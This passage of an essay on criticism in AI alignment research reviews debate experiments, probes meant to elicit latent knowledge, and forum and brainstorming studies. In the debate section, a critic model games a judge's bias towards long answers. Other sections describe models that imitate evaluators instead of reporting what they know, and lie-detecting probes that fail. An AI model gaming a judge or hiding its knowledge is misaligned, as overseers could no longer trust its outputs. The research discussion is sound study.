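Three levels of such arguments would have about 970,000 claims at the bottom, but Bob would still catch a lie in roughly one debate out of 64. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses people's judgements without assuming anything about how they reach them. When an argument depends on every step, no such protocol can do much better than checking them all. This result supports the decision to abandon the original hope.

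#### Tests of debate

In Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it using the true answers. More importantly, its accuracy stayed near the peak instead of falling. This is a practical advantage because developers who don't have the true answers couldn't tell when to stop training.

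The critic also exploited the judge's bias towards long answers. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limiting criticisms to 150 words prevented this, but it also kept the critic from explaining some points clearly. Each debate consisted of one criticism and sometimes a reply, so the debates couldn't show whether obfuscated arguments would appear in longer exchanges.

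Results also depend on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate improved human judgements, but its effect on weaker AI judges ranged from significant gains to losses in accuracy. A newer objection would apply even if the judge always chose correctly. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a debater can influence what the judge believes about other matters by choosing which true statements to make and in what order.

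If researchers had dropped debate in 2020, they would have missed these theoretical results and a training method with some measurable benefits. The objection gave them a specific problem to solve, and each later protocol addresses it in a different way. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, so debate might still fail to supervise a system much more capable than its judge.

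### Eliciting latent knowledge

The main objection to early strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was that a model could learn to report what a person would believe. This gave researchers a reason to look for the model's knowledge in its internal activity instead of its answers.

In 2022, Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt published a method called contrast-consistent search. It shows the model a yes-or-no question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that marks exactly one of the two as true. People don't have to supply the right answers, so the method avoids rewarding a model for matching human mistakes.

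But consistency doesn't show whose opinion the pattern represents. A person also accepts one answer and rejects its opposite, so a prediction of what that person would say could pass the same test. Levinstein and Herrmann (*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, 2023) tested this method and another that learns from statements labelled true or false, and found that both failed to generalise in basic ways.

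*Not One Belief* (2026) similarly warns that a probe, a small classifier trained to read a model's internal activity, may learn to do the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents. The researchers trained a probe on a model's first answer in a conversation, then left the probe unchanged while the user replied. In one model, the probe's reading moved with whichever answer the model kept, so it may have been tracking the current answer rather than a settled belief behind it.

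Some probes detect lies well. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an earlier result in which a probe examined a model's responses in role-playing scenarios. The probe caught about 87% of the deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones.

Others fail in a way that closely resembles the original counterexample. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes trained only on cases where the model was supposed to answer truthfully. In those cases, the true answer is always the answer the instructions call for, so the training data can't show which of the two a probe has learned. On cases where the model was supposed to deceive, the probes' average score across four models was 0.376, where random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The probes tended to point to the false answer, even though a suitably trained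 probe could still find the truth in the model's internal activity.

The probe that detected lies in the role-playing scenarios had learned from pairs of examples, one with honest instructions and the other with deceptive ones. Such pairs help separate the truth from what the model has been told to say. But researchers can make them only where they know the truth themselves, and ELK is mainly about questions where they don't. ELK still has no solution that meets the worst-case standard. The early counterexamples remain useful because they suggest which tests a new probe should have to pass.

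### Rewarding correct answers alone

The simplest plan for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) was to reward a model for correct answers on easy cases and hope it would answer honestly on hard ones. Christiano and his co-authors considered this plan first in their vault example, but rejected it as a complete solution in 2021 because the model might learn to imitate human judgement instead of reporting what it knows.

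Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the objection into a theorem. They represent the world as a set of variables that affect one another, some of which the person giving feedback can't observe. They call an answer honest if the model assigns it the highest probability of being true, even if it is false.

In one example, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every label is right. A model that learns to predict the engineer's labels looks as good as one that learns whether the code works, until the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

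The theorem concerns feedback that is perfect during training but would be wrong in some other situation. If the training method doesn't distinguish between models that perform equally well in training, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator. A stronger, related theorem shows that if the feedback contains mistakes with a pattern the model can learn, every model that earns the maximum reward will reproduce those mistakes.

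The critics were therefore right that correct answers alone can't guarantee honesty. They reached this conclusion from an invented example more than four years before the proof.

The proof doesn't show how often training would go wrong. Real training methods may favour some models over others, as Turner argued in his exchange with Demski, and developers can examine a model's internal activity. However, Friedl and colleagues assume that the person and the model describe the world using the same variables. Dropping that assumption would bring back the problem of translating between their concepts and probably make honesty harder to achieve. Someone who wants a model to be honest most of the time can still reasonably train it on correct answers.

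### Wentworth's postmortem and the reply

Some researchers think the field works on flawed proposals for too long. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares most alignment research to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He argues that people choose problems where they can make visible progress, even when solving them won't remove the main dangers.

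Wentworth imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same time on debate and produces some small results. He feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep paying him. In Wentworth's opinion, Bob hasn't helped with any problem that is likely to decide whether alignment succeeds.

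In this story, the person who understands the objections best is the one who leaves. Strict criticism could then make a field worse at solving hard problems, if it drives people towards work that is easier to defend. Wentworth recommends recruiting new people rather than criticising more gently. He wants recruits with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics PhD, because he thinks they are more likely to see a way to start on the hard problems, and he wants them to have a community mostly separate from the existing field.

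He openly assumes that most researchers are avoiding the hard problems, and links to other essays for the arguments. The story of Alice and Bob is an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how many researchers behave like either of them.

One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* called its treatment of ELK and debate "massively overconfident". The commenter argued that the objections to these methods, unlike some theoretical objections, did not rule out a whole class of solutions, and that each method might still contribute to a combination of imperfect safeguards even if neither worked in the worst case. The commenter also pointed to published experiments on debate that would never have happened if the researchers had considered the problem hopeless. Newcomers should still learn the objections and practise builder-breaker, in the commenter's view, but they should also turn the objections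 into experiments.

Another commenter, Leo Gao, compared Wentworth's position to early criticism of neural networks. Many language researchers had said that the networks only imitated understanding and so were not progress towards real intelligence. That view became harder to defend as the networks improved. Wentworth accepted that progress on a hard problem doesn't always look like direct work on it. But he thought people could often see that a piece of work would be useless once the rest of the problem had been solved. He made an exception for research on what happens inside models, which he thought might plausibly be on track if the field had about ten times as long as he expected.

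Later results give each side some support. The impossibility theorem shows that one class of ELK strategies can't be guaranteed to work, which is the kind of result the first commenter said was missing. Debate has gained stronger theoretical guarantees and reduced cheating in a training experiment, so Bob's choice looks better than it did in 2024. But the experiment used mathematics problems with known answers, so Wentworth could reasonably reply that it doesn't address the problem he cares about, supervising systems that people can't check.

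### Survivorship bias

The surviving examples probably exaggerate how often a criticised proposal recovers, partly because anyone choosing them today already knows how they turned out. Human feedback, debate and ELK are easy to follow because people kept working on them and publishing the results. An idea that its author abandoned after one discouraging conversation leaves no revised protocol and often no record. The plan to reward correct answers alone is unusual among rejected proposals because it appeared in an influential report and other researchers later proved a theorem about it.

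These proposals were also criticised under unusually favourable conditions. Christiano helped write both the original debate proposal and the main objection to it, and he and his co-authors supplied both the strategies and the counterexamples for ELK. They had colleagues to work with and good reasons to look for fixes, while an unknown author who receives the same objection from a stranger on a forum may have neither. The histories of debate and ELK are therefore better evidence about criticism from a proposal's own supporters than about harsh criticism from outside.

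An investigator could reduce the bias by following every proposal from a particular date. The 197 entries to the ELK prize would be one possible starting point, since many of them won nothing. That list would still omit ideas that people decided not to submit.

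## What authors, critics and moderators report from the forums

Authors, critics and moderators can describe losses that don't show up in contest results or published proposals. The most detailed accounts come from a long argument on LessWrong about one prolific commenter, Said Achmiz. In 2025 Oliver Habryka, the site's head moderator, announced in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that he was banning Achmiz for three years.

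Little of the argument was about alignment. One of the threads the two sides examined most closely was about whether a post had explained yeast well enough for a reader to bake bread or make cider. But alignment researchers post on the same site under the same rules, and many of the same people vote on their posts.

Habryka often asked people what they thought of LessWrong's culture, and more than half the time they gave one of two descriptions. Some said that the site forces people to get their arguments together, and that this makes it one of the most valuable forums on the internet. Others said that they had put a lot of work into a post, and commenters had condescendingly torn apart a detail the argument didn't depend on. Habryka thinks both descriptions are right.

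Habryka also fears two opposite kinds of decline. If sneering took over, fewer people would venture new ideas and the site would quietly die. In the other, which he calls the LinkedIn attractor, people praise one another because everyone benefits from having a protected reputation, and outsiders can't tell whose work is any good. Such empty praise does nothing to prevent false acceptance. Many users told Habryka that Achmiz kept LessWrong from going that way, and he agrees that Achmiz helped.

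### How questions become expensive

Habryka's best guess is that answering a critical comment well enough to satisfy most readers takes about five times as long as writing it. At that rate, if six readers each spend ten minutes questioning a rough proposal, the author needs about five hours to reply. An author who expects this may decide that a sketch isn't worth posting, even if every question is polite.

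The time it takes to answer a criticism, relative to the time it takes to make it, must vary a great deal. An author who is asked for an example can supply one in a minute if they already have it in mind. The obfuscated-arguments objection to debate takes only a few sentences to state, but researchers spent years answering it.

The critic can also stop at any time without explanation, while the author usually feels responsible for answering. The critic risks little, because any answer, good or bad, makes the question look worth asking. Habryka doesn't think this matters much where people trust each other, but he thinks a hostile critic could wear down almost any author this way, more or less regardless of how good the writing is. If so, the burden of answering would be a poor filter for ideas, because it would keep away the authors with the least time or patience, whose ideas could be as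 good as anyone's.

He compares forums with mathematics seminars, where someone may politely ask how the speaker got from one step of a proof to the next. The person asking may be confused or may have spotted a flaw, and people in the room can usually tell which. If the same person keeps asking questions that are easy to answer, the others lose patience and ask for fewer interruptions. On a forum, readers come and go, nobody hears a tone of voice, and a thread can branch without limit.

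Voting may make criticism harder on authors. According to Habryka, a critical first comment usually gets upvotes, but fewer people vote on each successive reply. He believes that about three levels down, the only voters left are moderators and a few very active users with strong opinions. An author whose replies are downvoted there may conclude that the whole site disapproves. However, Habryka hadn't looked at the voting data and wasn't confident in this explanation.

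In 2023 Raymond Arnold, one of the moderators, called most of Achmiz's comments reasonable and good. He valued Achmiz's resistance to fashionable ideas and thought his first few comments on a post were usually worthwhile, but objected to the long exchanges that followed. If Arnold is right, a community could keep much of the benefit of a strict critic by limiting how long an author must keep answering.

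### The case for persistent questions

Zack M. Davis (2026), in *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, argues that a forum like LessWrong can force people to get their arguments together only if commenters point out whatever is wrong, including minor errors that could mislead a reader. Davis, a friend of Achmiz who has written over 100 posts for the site, notes that the unhappy authors in Habryka's account don't say the commenters were mistaken.

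Davis gives an example of persistent criticism that helped. Readers had misunderstood the conclusion of a post that took months to write, so Davis emailed Achmiz a new version. Achmiz found it confusing and kept pointing out where a favourite analogy failed, until Davis cut it. The passage became less engaging but clearer, and Davis thinks most people would have given in sooner to spare a friend's feelings. This is the friendly kind of adversarial critique that Demski recommends. But the exchange was private and Davis had asked for the criticism, so it doesn't show how the same persistence affects a stranger who has just posted a first idea in public.

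Davis calls effort ratios "logically irrelevant". Checking something is usually easier than creating it, so questions naturally take less work than answers. An honest author benefits from learning about a flaw, and anyone who knows the answer can supply it. Readers can vote down a foolish question, and thorough answers often earn more points than the questions. For these reasons, Davis doesn't think an unanswered question should make an author look defeated.

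But Davis also defends readers who treat silence as some evidence that the author has no answer. Achmiz had written in 2020 that readers should assume authors are ignorant if they ignore simple requests for a definition or an example. He explained the same day that the author didn't have to reply personally, and in 2023 he encouraged people to ignore comments they didn't expect to be productive. If readers do draw conclusions from silence, ignoring a question hurts the author's standing, as Habryka claims. The harm is probably greatest for unknown authors, because readers have no earlier work to judge them by.

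A request for an example is also harder to meet when the idea is new. Someone with a finished theory should be able to give one, but a person with a hunch may not have one yet. Whether that person posts will depend on how readers treat "I don't know" as an answer.

Davis thinks people can learn to take criticism well, and that a forum devoted to clear thinking shouldn't restrain its critics to suit those who haven't. In this view, banning a critic like Achmiz selects for writers who don't care whether what they say is true. But a forum that does nothing about exhausting threads could instead favour people who enjoy arguing, and they may not have the best ideas.

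### Did authors leave?

Habryka wrote that many top authors had named Achmiz as a main reason for not wanting to post or comment. He added that he would have imposed the ban even without these complaints. Earlier in 2025, when Achmiz asked for examples, Habryka had guessed that these authors included more than half of those who had written over ten posts that Achmiz commented on. He named five people, including himself, and mentioned dozens of others.

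Davis checked two of the names, and neither man's own statement supports the claim that Achmiz kept him away. The blogger Scott Alexander said he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Jacob Falkovich had written in 2018 that his negative impression had "flipped entirely to become positive". Habryka answered that he had talked about Achmiz with both men years before. Alexander later said he didn't remember the conversation but trusted Habryka's account of it.

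Another LessWrong user searched Habryka's announcement and its comments for top authors who had left because of Achmiz. The only known candidate was Duncan Sabien, but the user set him aside because Habryka had said that the conflict between the two men played no substantial part in the decision to ban Achmiz. Several prominent writers, including Wei Dai and Alicorn, regretted the ban, and others had found Achmiz sometimes irritating and sometimes useful. The user acknowledged that anyone who had left for good wouldn't have been there to comment.

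Davis collected statements from authors on both sides. Sabien had reported in 2023 that he withheld a post from LessWrong because of Achmiz. Four other authors described Achmiz's comments as unpleasant or harmful to their experience, or thought the site would be better without him. One of them didn't favour site-wide bans for making people uncomfortable. Another thought letting authors block Achmiz from their own posts was enough, and said a year later that he had since liked several of Achmiz's comments.

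Falkovich changed his mind because Achmiz explained that he was disagreeable on purpose. Until then, Falkovich had taken Achmiz's comments as signs of dislike. Afterward he found the criticism easier to accept, although it was no less strict. Critics who first explain why they are asking a blunt question might deter fewer authors, with little extra effort.

Counting departures can't settle how many ideas a forum loses, because authors can stay and post only the ideas they feel able to defend.

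### Half-formed ideas in front of a crowd

In *Killing Socrates*, Sabien argues that a community benefits from having one or two people who question everything, but suffers when many copy them. He says such critics can attack any claim without defending one of their own. They make contributing harder for others, and they gain status without contributing much themselves. Sabien would rather people helped develop unfinished ideas, and he accuses some commenters of treating such ideas as harmful.

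He predicts a downward spiral in which the most sensitive authors leave first, the rest each face more criticism, and the next most sensitive then leave. Suppose 100 authors receive 100 critical comments a week. If ten leave, the other 90 receive about 1.1 each. If another ten find that too much and leave, the average rises to 1.25. But if the remaining 90 can each tolerate two a week, the spiral stops after the first ten departures. The critics may also write less when there are fewer posts to criticise.

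Some testimony supports the first step. Sabien quotes Vaniver, another longtime user. When LessWrong had little new material, Vaniver asked authors what would persuade them to write more there, and they said harsh comments were a huge drawback. The later steps are less certain. By 2023, Arnold thought enough people were posting that he worried less about annoying commenters killing the site, even though Achmiz was still there. Sabien's explanation was that a steady arrival of people worried about AI could slow the decline without reversing it.

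An anonymous member of the EA Forum reposted the essay there as *We're losing creators due to our nitpicking culture*. This person had been a member for over seven years and had more or less stopped posting on either forum for the reasons Sabien gives. They guessed, without a count to support it, that tens to more than a hundred people leave silently for every well-known departure.

Several people who replied recognised the problem. One had heard from a number of central figures in effective altruism that they hated posting on the forum and were scared of the comments. Another felt able to post only when strong emotion outweighed the fear, and suspected this was why scandals drew so many more comments than other subjects. Apart from any criticism, the same person was discouraged because a rough idea looked poor beside the many front-page posts by people with doctorates who did the research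 as part of their jobs.

This commenter also thought the EA Forum was better than most at preventing rudeness and that people there went out of their way to thank authors, but the fear persisted. Politeness may reduce deterrence, but it can't remove the part that comes from high standards or a large audience. Self-reports can't separate these influences, but experimenters can by giving people hostile or friendly criticism of the same work.

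Another person replied that they preferred to remove falsehoods later in a train of thought, because people sometimes need rough approximations to find something true. An author might start from a rough generalisation, such as that adults are smarter than children, on the way to a more interesting point. A commenter interrupts to say that some children are smarter than some adults. The correction is right, but the discussion never reaches the point. After this has happened often enough, the author expects the interruption while typing the first premise, and closes the draft.

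#### Sheltering an idea

In *Butterfly Ideas*, Elizabeth Van Nostrand describes telling friends that something is a "butterfly idea" when it is still too fragile for an argument. This tells them that she wants encouragement, and that exploring the idea with her doesn't commit them to agreeing with it or acting on it. A start-up where she once worked had a similar code word for vague worries. Staff could raise a concern before they had a solid case for it, so the company heard about problems earlier. Postponing the argument can therefore protect an early criticism as well as an early proposal.

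In one of her examples, a friend suggested something that would have demanded a lot from her. She began to argue, and the friend asked her to stop ruining their dreams, so they talked instead about the friend's goals and reasons. Within a week all her objections had proved correct and they dropped the plan, but she had learned what would appeal to her friend in future. Exploring the idea took a lot of effort, which she thought worthwhile only because they were so close. She would have wished anyone else luck and moved on. Few strangers on a forum will do more than that, so an author may need to get this kind of help from friends or paid mentors, such as the ones Refine provided.

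Van Nostrand almost never discusses butterfly ideas on the public internet, even where nobody is hostile, because people don't read carefully and respond to a simplified version. She publishes only the most defensible part of what she thinks. Her other ideas survive in private, but she regrets a little that she doesn't post more, since it would help her find new people interested in the same questions.

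One of her essays also survived early exposure. She talked about the idea in public before it was ready, and the shouting that followed made it harder for her to think. After she had developed the idea, a combative discussion with John Wentworth improved it. This is a single example, but it suggests that the same author may find combative discussion harmful early on and useful later.

Someone in the LessWrong comments on *Butterfly Ideas* asked whether an online group could shelter new ideas in this way. One reply, which matches Van Nostrand's view, was that people who aren't paying full attention are bad at nurturing ideas, and that groups encourage them to respond anyway. Another reader thought serious, focused groups could manage it. The physicist Richard Feynman was astonished by a wartime committee whose members each raised a new consideration, remembered what the others had said, and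 chose the best argument without anyone having to repeat it.

*The direction I'd like to see LW moving in as a community* argues that new ideas are easier to criticise than established ones because fewer people have worked on their evidence and vocabulary, and that criticism discourages new thinkers more than established ones. It concludes that the ideas that survive will tend to have champions who don't listen to criticism much, which is the opposite of what critics want. The post proposes "baby criticism", in which readers assume that a post contains a good idea, ask for examples and predictions, and concentrate on the parts that seem right but vague.

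One reader worried that cranks would exploit this, and suggested that authors label their posts, with labels ranging from "just thinking aloud" to "nitpicking welcome". Another asked for real examples of comments with the right attitude, but received only hypothetical ones. Asking for predictions would probably keep out cranks better than praise would, since it is friendly but still exposes ideas that have no substance.

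### What alignment researchers say

After a retreat with many alignment researchers in or before 2019, one participant reported in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* that the vast majority of them posted and commented on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum much less than the participant would have liked, or not at all. The participant had no chance to ask them why, but guessed that the reasons might include harsh criticism, downvotes, a lack of replies and the prospect of leaving a public record of being wrong. The post also points out that because people differ in sensitivity, discouragement strong enough to stop thick-skinned people from posting bad material will also stop some sensitive people from posting good material.

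The researchers who answered mostly gave other reasons. Rohin Shah, who had questioned Christiano about failure stories, said he was put off by how few people on the forums shared his outlook. He associated the dominant view with security mindset, precision, and a demand that any idea connect by logical steps to a full solution to AI safety. Shah thought a critical comment from someone who prized precision might well be useless to him, "but I'll feel obligated to reply anyway". Shah's account supports Habryka's claim about obligation and doesn't involve rudeness.

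Shah wrote two chapters of a series about teaching AI systems human values partly to show people with the dominant outlook why someone might think differently. The third chapter, which contained what he really wanted to say, received fewer upvotes than most of the earlier material. Readers may simply have liked it less, but an author who watches the votes would learn to write more of what the audience already believes.

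Another researcher avoided the forums because they didn't want the voting system to pull their research taste towards the LessWrong average. They also found posting "super-costly", because they thought readers expected posts to be as polished as those of the site's best-known essayists, when they should have been informal research conversation. Others said that comments took too long to write, or that hasty ones would make them look bad. These people all explained themselves in a public thread, so the researchers who fear criticism most are probably missing from it.

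Moving a conversation out of public view seems to help. Shah and Alex Turner once switched from forum comments to private messages while discussing a proposal, and Shah estimated that they reached the same level of understanding about five times as fast. He mainly credited the quick replies, but he could also state things without justification and explain only the points they disagreed on. Few others could have followed the exchange, so he posted a summary afterwards.

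Turner has also said that Quintin Pope's arguments in shared documents were largely why he abandoned, within about two weeks, a view of the whole problem that he had formed over four years. The criticism was in writing and severely damaged his original ideas, but he contrasted it with public comment sections, where people try hard not to look wrong. Perhaps the audience, more than the strictness, makes strict criticism hard to use.

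People with less standing in the field do report hostility. A self-described layperson who had spent time on Yudkowsky's arguments said they would never post their questions and criticisms on LessWrong. They expected condescension from him or from people who had learned it from him, and thought the site had become more hostile since "Death with Dignity", a 2022 essay in which Yudkowsky treated human survival as very unlikely. They also objected to his complaint that people were drowning the field in poor ideas, and said that someone with a contribution to make can't tell whether he means them. Such a general warning deters people who doubt themselves, whether or not their ideas are good, and may not affect overconfident people at all.

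A writer who argued for alternatives to alignment blamed the argument's poor reception on the combination of an unknown author, counterintuitive reasoning and an unwelcome conclusion. The writer thought any two of these would have been manageable, and regretted not waiting until they had an explanation that people around them found easier to follow. Early criticism may therefore be hardest on outsiders with unusual ideas, although such ideas are also more likely than most to be wrong.

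Some alignment researchers value the forums for their standards. One who had spent years in academia said the difference was like "night and day" in LessWrong's favour, and thought people undervalued its civility and rigour. This researcher found civility and rigour compatible, as you would expect of someone who had mostly received polite and careful objections.

In *Share AI safety ideas both crazy and not 2*, a thread that invites untested proposals, one user worries that a single bad-tempered downvote can leave a new post with a negative score, so that nobody reads it even if it solves alignment. An author whose post is ignored gets no counterexample to work on and may never learn whether the idea was wrong.

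### Remedies the forums have tried

Since 2018, LessWrong has let authors block particular people from commenting on their posts. According to Davis, an author needs 50 karma (points earned from votes) to do this on a personal blog post and 2,000 on a front-page post. Newcomers with new ideas therefore have the least protection on the front page, where the audience is largest.

Eight users had blocked Achmiz. Davis argues that this made a site-wide ban unnecessary, because anyone who disliked his comments could block him too. Habryka replies that Achmiz publicly criticised authors who used the blocking tool, which made others reluctant to use it. Davis considers those remarks legitimate and says they didn't stop the tool from working. Eight seems few compared with Habryka's estimate of more than half of a large group of authors, but some authors may have lacked the karma to use the tool,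 not known about it, or wanted to avoid a confrontation.

Blocking a critic also deprives readers of that critic's objections. Arnold accepted this loss because the critic could write a separate post and he thought authors would write more if they enjoyed the site. He was more worried about posts that try to change the community's rules, where blocking opponents could distort the outcome. An influential alignment proposal might deserve the same caution, since wrongly accepting one affects people other than the author.

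In 2023 the moderators tried a narrower measure, limiting Achmiz to three comments per post per week for three months. The limit kept the early comments that Arnold found useful and cut off the long exchanges. Habryka says Achmiz behaved better for a few months afterwards and then returned to his earlier habits. Habryka doesn't report whether authors posted more ideas in the meantime.

Other remedies let authors choose a smaller audience or lower readers' expectations. Both forums have a section for short, informal posts. The EA Forum also lets people share drafts with other users and has held a Draft Amnesty day for unpolished work. On LessWrong, authors with at least 100 karma have been able to ask a member of the site's team for comments on a draft. One EA Forum user wanted authors to be able to turn comments off and take important feedback by private message. This would protect the author,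 but readers would not see any objections the author ignored.

*Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* suggested real-time discussions that readers would vote on as a single piece, giving both participants the same score so that neither would appear to lose. LessWrong later introduced a dialogue format. Some readers thought it was a great addition, while others found most of the dialogues poor reading. Readers' opinions are an incomplete test of the format, because a dialogue could help its participants develop ideas even if the transcript is dull.

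Better records would help show how criticism affects the posting of new ideas. One member of LessWrong's moderation team wanted more authors to use the blocking tool because it lets moderators see whom authors prefer to avoid, even if they don't complain. Tracking down people who left quietly takes a lot of work. The team could also compare how often authors post rough ideas before and after they block someone. Authors who block people may differ from the rest, so a fairer test would offer private feedback to a random half of new authors and count how many ideas each half posted afterward.

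In July 2025, before Achmiz was banned from LessWrong, one reader guessed that losing him would make the site about 5% less valuable to them, and didn't think they would miss the kind of posts that his comments prevented. In 2026 the same reader said the site's value to them had fallen over the past year, but they weren't sure how much of the decline was due to the ban.

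## Experiments on criticism during brainstorming

An author who stops posting may blame harsh comments, but nobody can see what they would have posted without them. In a laboratory, researchers can give similar groups different instructions about criticism and count the ideas each group produces. Most of these experiments test the rule against criticism that Alex Osborn, an advertising executive, introduced in the late 1940s as part of his brainstorming technique. The technique also asked groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones and build on each other's suggestions.

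Osborn thought that people who feared ridicule would keep their ideas to themselves. In a passage that Williams quotes, he called creativity "so delicate a flower that praise tends to make it bloom". He still wanted ideas to be criticised, but only later. Berkun explains in *In Defense of Brainstorming* that the aim was to produce a long list of ideas in a short time, which a smaller group would then review and improve. Osborn's rule set no limit on how strict that review should be. Some companies have enforced the rule firmly. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Negotiation research you can use*, facilitators at the design firm IDEO have rung a bell when someone criticised a colleague's idea.

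Osborn also claimed that the average person could think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In 1958 Taylor, Berry and Block tested this by comparing groups of four with "nominal groups", in which researchers pool the ideas of four people who worked alone and count duplicates once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 experiments of this kind. Nominal groups did better in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used groups of two, found no difference.

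### Why groups produced fewer ideas

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments in Tübingen, Germany, to find out what was holding groups back. People might be free riding, or leaving the work to others. They might feel evaluation apprehension and withhold ideas for fear of being judged. Or they might lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time, which is called production blocking.

In the first experiment, 48 schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. The experimenters told some boys that they would assess each person's ideas, and others that they would assess only the combined output of four people. Individual assessment raised the average for real groups from 24 ideas to 32, and for nominal groups from 65 to 84. The gap between real and nominal groups remained, although individual assessment should have closed it if free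 riding were the main problem.

An assistant also rated these ideas for originality and feasibility. Average quality hardly varied, but groups that produced more ideas also produced more good ones (a correlation of 0.82). Diehl and Stroebe decided that rating quality added too little to justify the work, so they only counted ideas in the later experiments.

The second experiment tested how fear of evaluation affected 36 psychology students working alone. Some believed that judges behind a one-way mirror were rating their ideas. Others believed that social psychology classes would watch a video of them. Students in both situations averaged about 26 ideas per topic, compared with about 47 for students who expected no such audience. The difference was about as large for uncontroversial topics, such as improving television, as for politically sensitive ones, such as reducing the number of foreign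 workers.

Nobody criticised these students, so the expectation of judgement was enough to reduce their output. An author drafting a post alone for a critical audience is in a similar position, and even a polite forum might lose many ideas this way. The students also reported feeling no less at ease than the others, so a survey that asks forum authors whether they feel afraid could miss part of the effect. The experiment can't show whether the students withheld their worst ideas or some of their best, so we can't judge from it whether deterrence does harm. The correlation from the first experiment doesn't settle this, because people who are afraid of looking foolish may lose a different mix of good and bad ideas from people who simply run out. An earlier study with a similar mirror, by Maginn and Harris, found no significant drop in output.

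Diehl and Stroebe next asked whether evaluation apprehension explained the shortfall in groups. If members of a group already worry about each other's opinions, adding outside judges should affect them less than it affects people working alone. In the third experiment, 64 students brainstormed about foreign workers, with or without the threat of outside evaluation. Among students who expected individual assessment, the threat reduced the output of nominal groups from 102 ideas to 66, and of real groups from about 53 to 40. The drop was larger for people working alone, as predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only two groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

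The threat had little effect when students expected only their combined output to be assessed. A researcher might therefore feel safer posting a rough idea with coauthors than alone, although nobody in this experiment had a reputation at stake.

For the fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe built a system of lights to create production blocking without a conversation. Four students sat in separate rooms and suggested ways to reduce unemployment. When one spoke, a light came on in the other rooms, and the others had to wait until it went off. Only some could hear each other's ideas through earphones. In another version, the students could ignore the lights.

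Students who had to wait produced about half as many ideas or fewer:

| Condition | Average number of different ideas from four people |
|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, waiting their turn, hearing the others | 38 |
| Separate rooms, waiting their turn, not hearing the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, free to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Working alone | 106 |

The three conditions with waiting did not differ significantly. Students who knew that the others couldn't hear them still produced few ideas, so fear of the group's opinion could not have been the main reason for the low output. Lack of time doesn't explain it either, since talk filled only 73% of the session in face-to-face groups. Diehl and Stroebe suggested that waiting prevents people from developing new thoughts, or that people in a group feel less obliged to keep going. They recommended that people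 develop ideas alone and then evaluate them together.

Production blocking was the largest cause of lost ideas in these groups, but it hardly affects a forum, where people can all write at once. Fear of evaluation may still matter there. The Tübingen groups all followed Osborn's rule against criticism, which forum authors don't have to protect them and which may have removed much of the fear that group members would otherwise have felt towards each other.

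Two other findings suggest who would hold back most. In 1969 Collaros and Anderson told some members of brainstorming groups that everyone else in their group had brainstormed before. These members produced the fewest ideas and reported feeling more inhibited than people who were told nothing about expertise. Diehl and Stroebe point out that these members may have thought their contributions weren't needed, a belief that could also discourage a newcomer on a forum full of specialists. In 1995 Camacho and Paulus found that groups of socially anxious people did worse than groups of less anxious people, but the same difference did not appear when people worked alone. If this holds for researchers, those who hold back in front of an audience have no fewer ideas to offer than their colleagues.

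### Telling groups to criticise

Unlike these experiments, *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, 2004) compared groups that were free to criticise with groups that weren't. The researchers asked 52 groups of five women from the University of California, Berkeley, to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion in the San Francisco Bay Area. One woman in each group wrote down the ideas while the other four talked for 20 minutes.

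The experimenters told all the groups to come up with as many good solutions as they could, and gave some groups no other instructions. They told the others that the best way to find good solutions is to produce many, and not to be afraid to say anything that came to mind. They also told some of these groups not to criticise anyone's ideas, and told the rest, "you SHOULD debate and even criticize each other's ideas". They attributed both pieces of advice about criticism to "most studies".

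Afterwards each woman wrote down any ideas she had thought of but not mentioned, and any new ones. The researchers calculated each woman's total by adding these to a quarter of her group's ideas. They repeated the experiment in Paris with 39 groups of students, mostly women, who discussed traffic there.

| Average number of ideas | No further instructions | Told not to criticise | Told to debate and criticise |
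|---|---|---|---|
| Per group during discussion, US | 19.78 | 23.65 | 24.82 |
| Per group during discussion, France | 15.50 | 18.29 | 21.00 |
| Per person after discussion, US | 0.92 | 1.68 | 2.06 |
| Per person after discussion, France | 1.75 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Total per person, US | 5.86 | 7.59 | 8.26 |
| Total per person, France | 5.70 | 5.96 | 6.45 |

In the US, groups told to debate produced significantly more ideas during the discussion than groups given no further instructions (p < 0.03). But groups told not to criticize did not differ significantly from either of the others. The same was true in France. The American debate groups averaged only 1.2 more ideas than the groups told not to criticize, and the reported statistics suggest the true difference could plausibly have been between about three fewer ideas and about six more.

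The significant comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of criticism. The debate groups were encouraged to produce many ideas and speak freely, while the groups without instructions were not. That encouragement could account for some or all of the advantage. Only the comparison between the debate groups and the groups with the rule isolates the advice about criticism.

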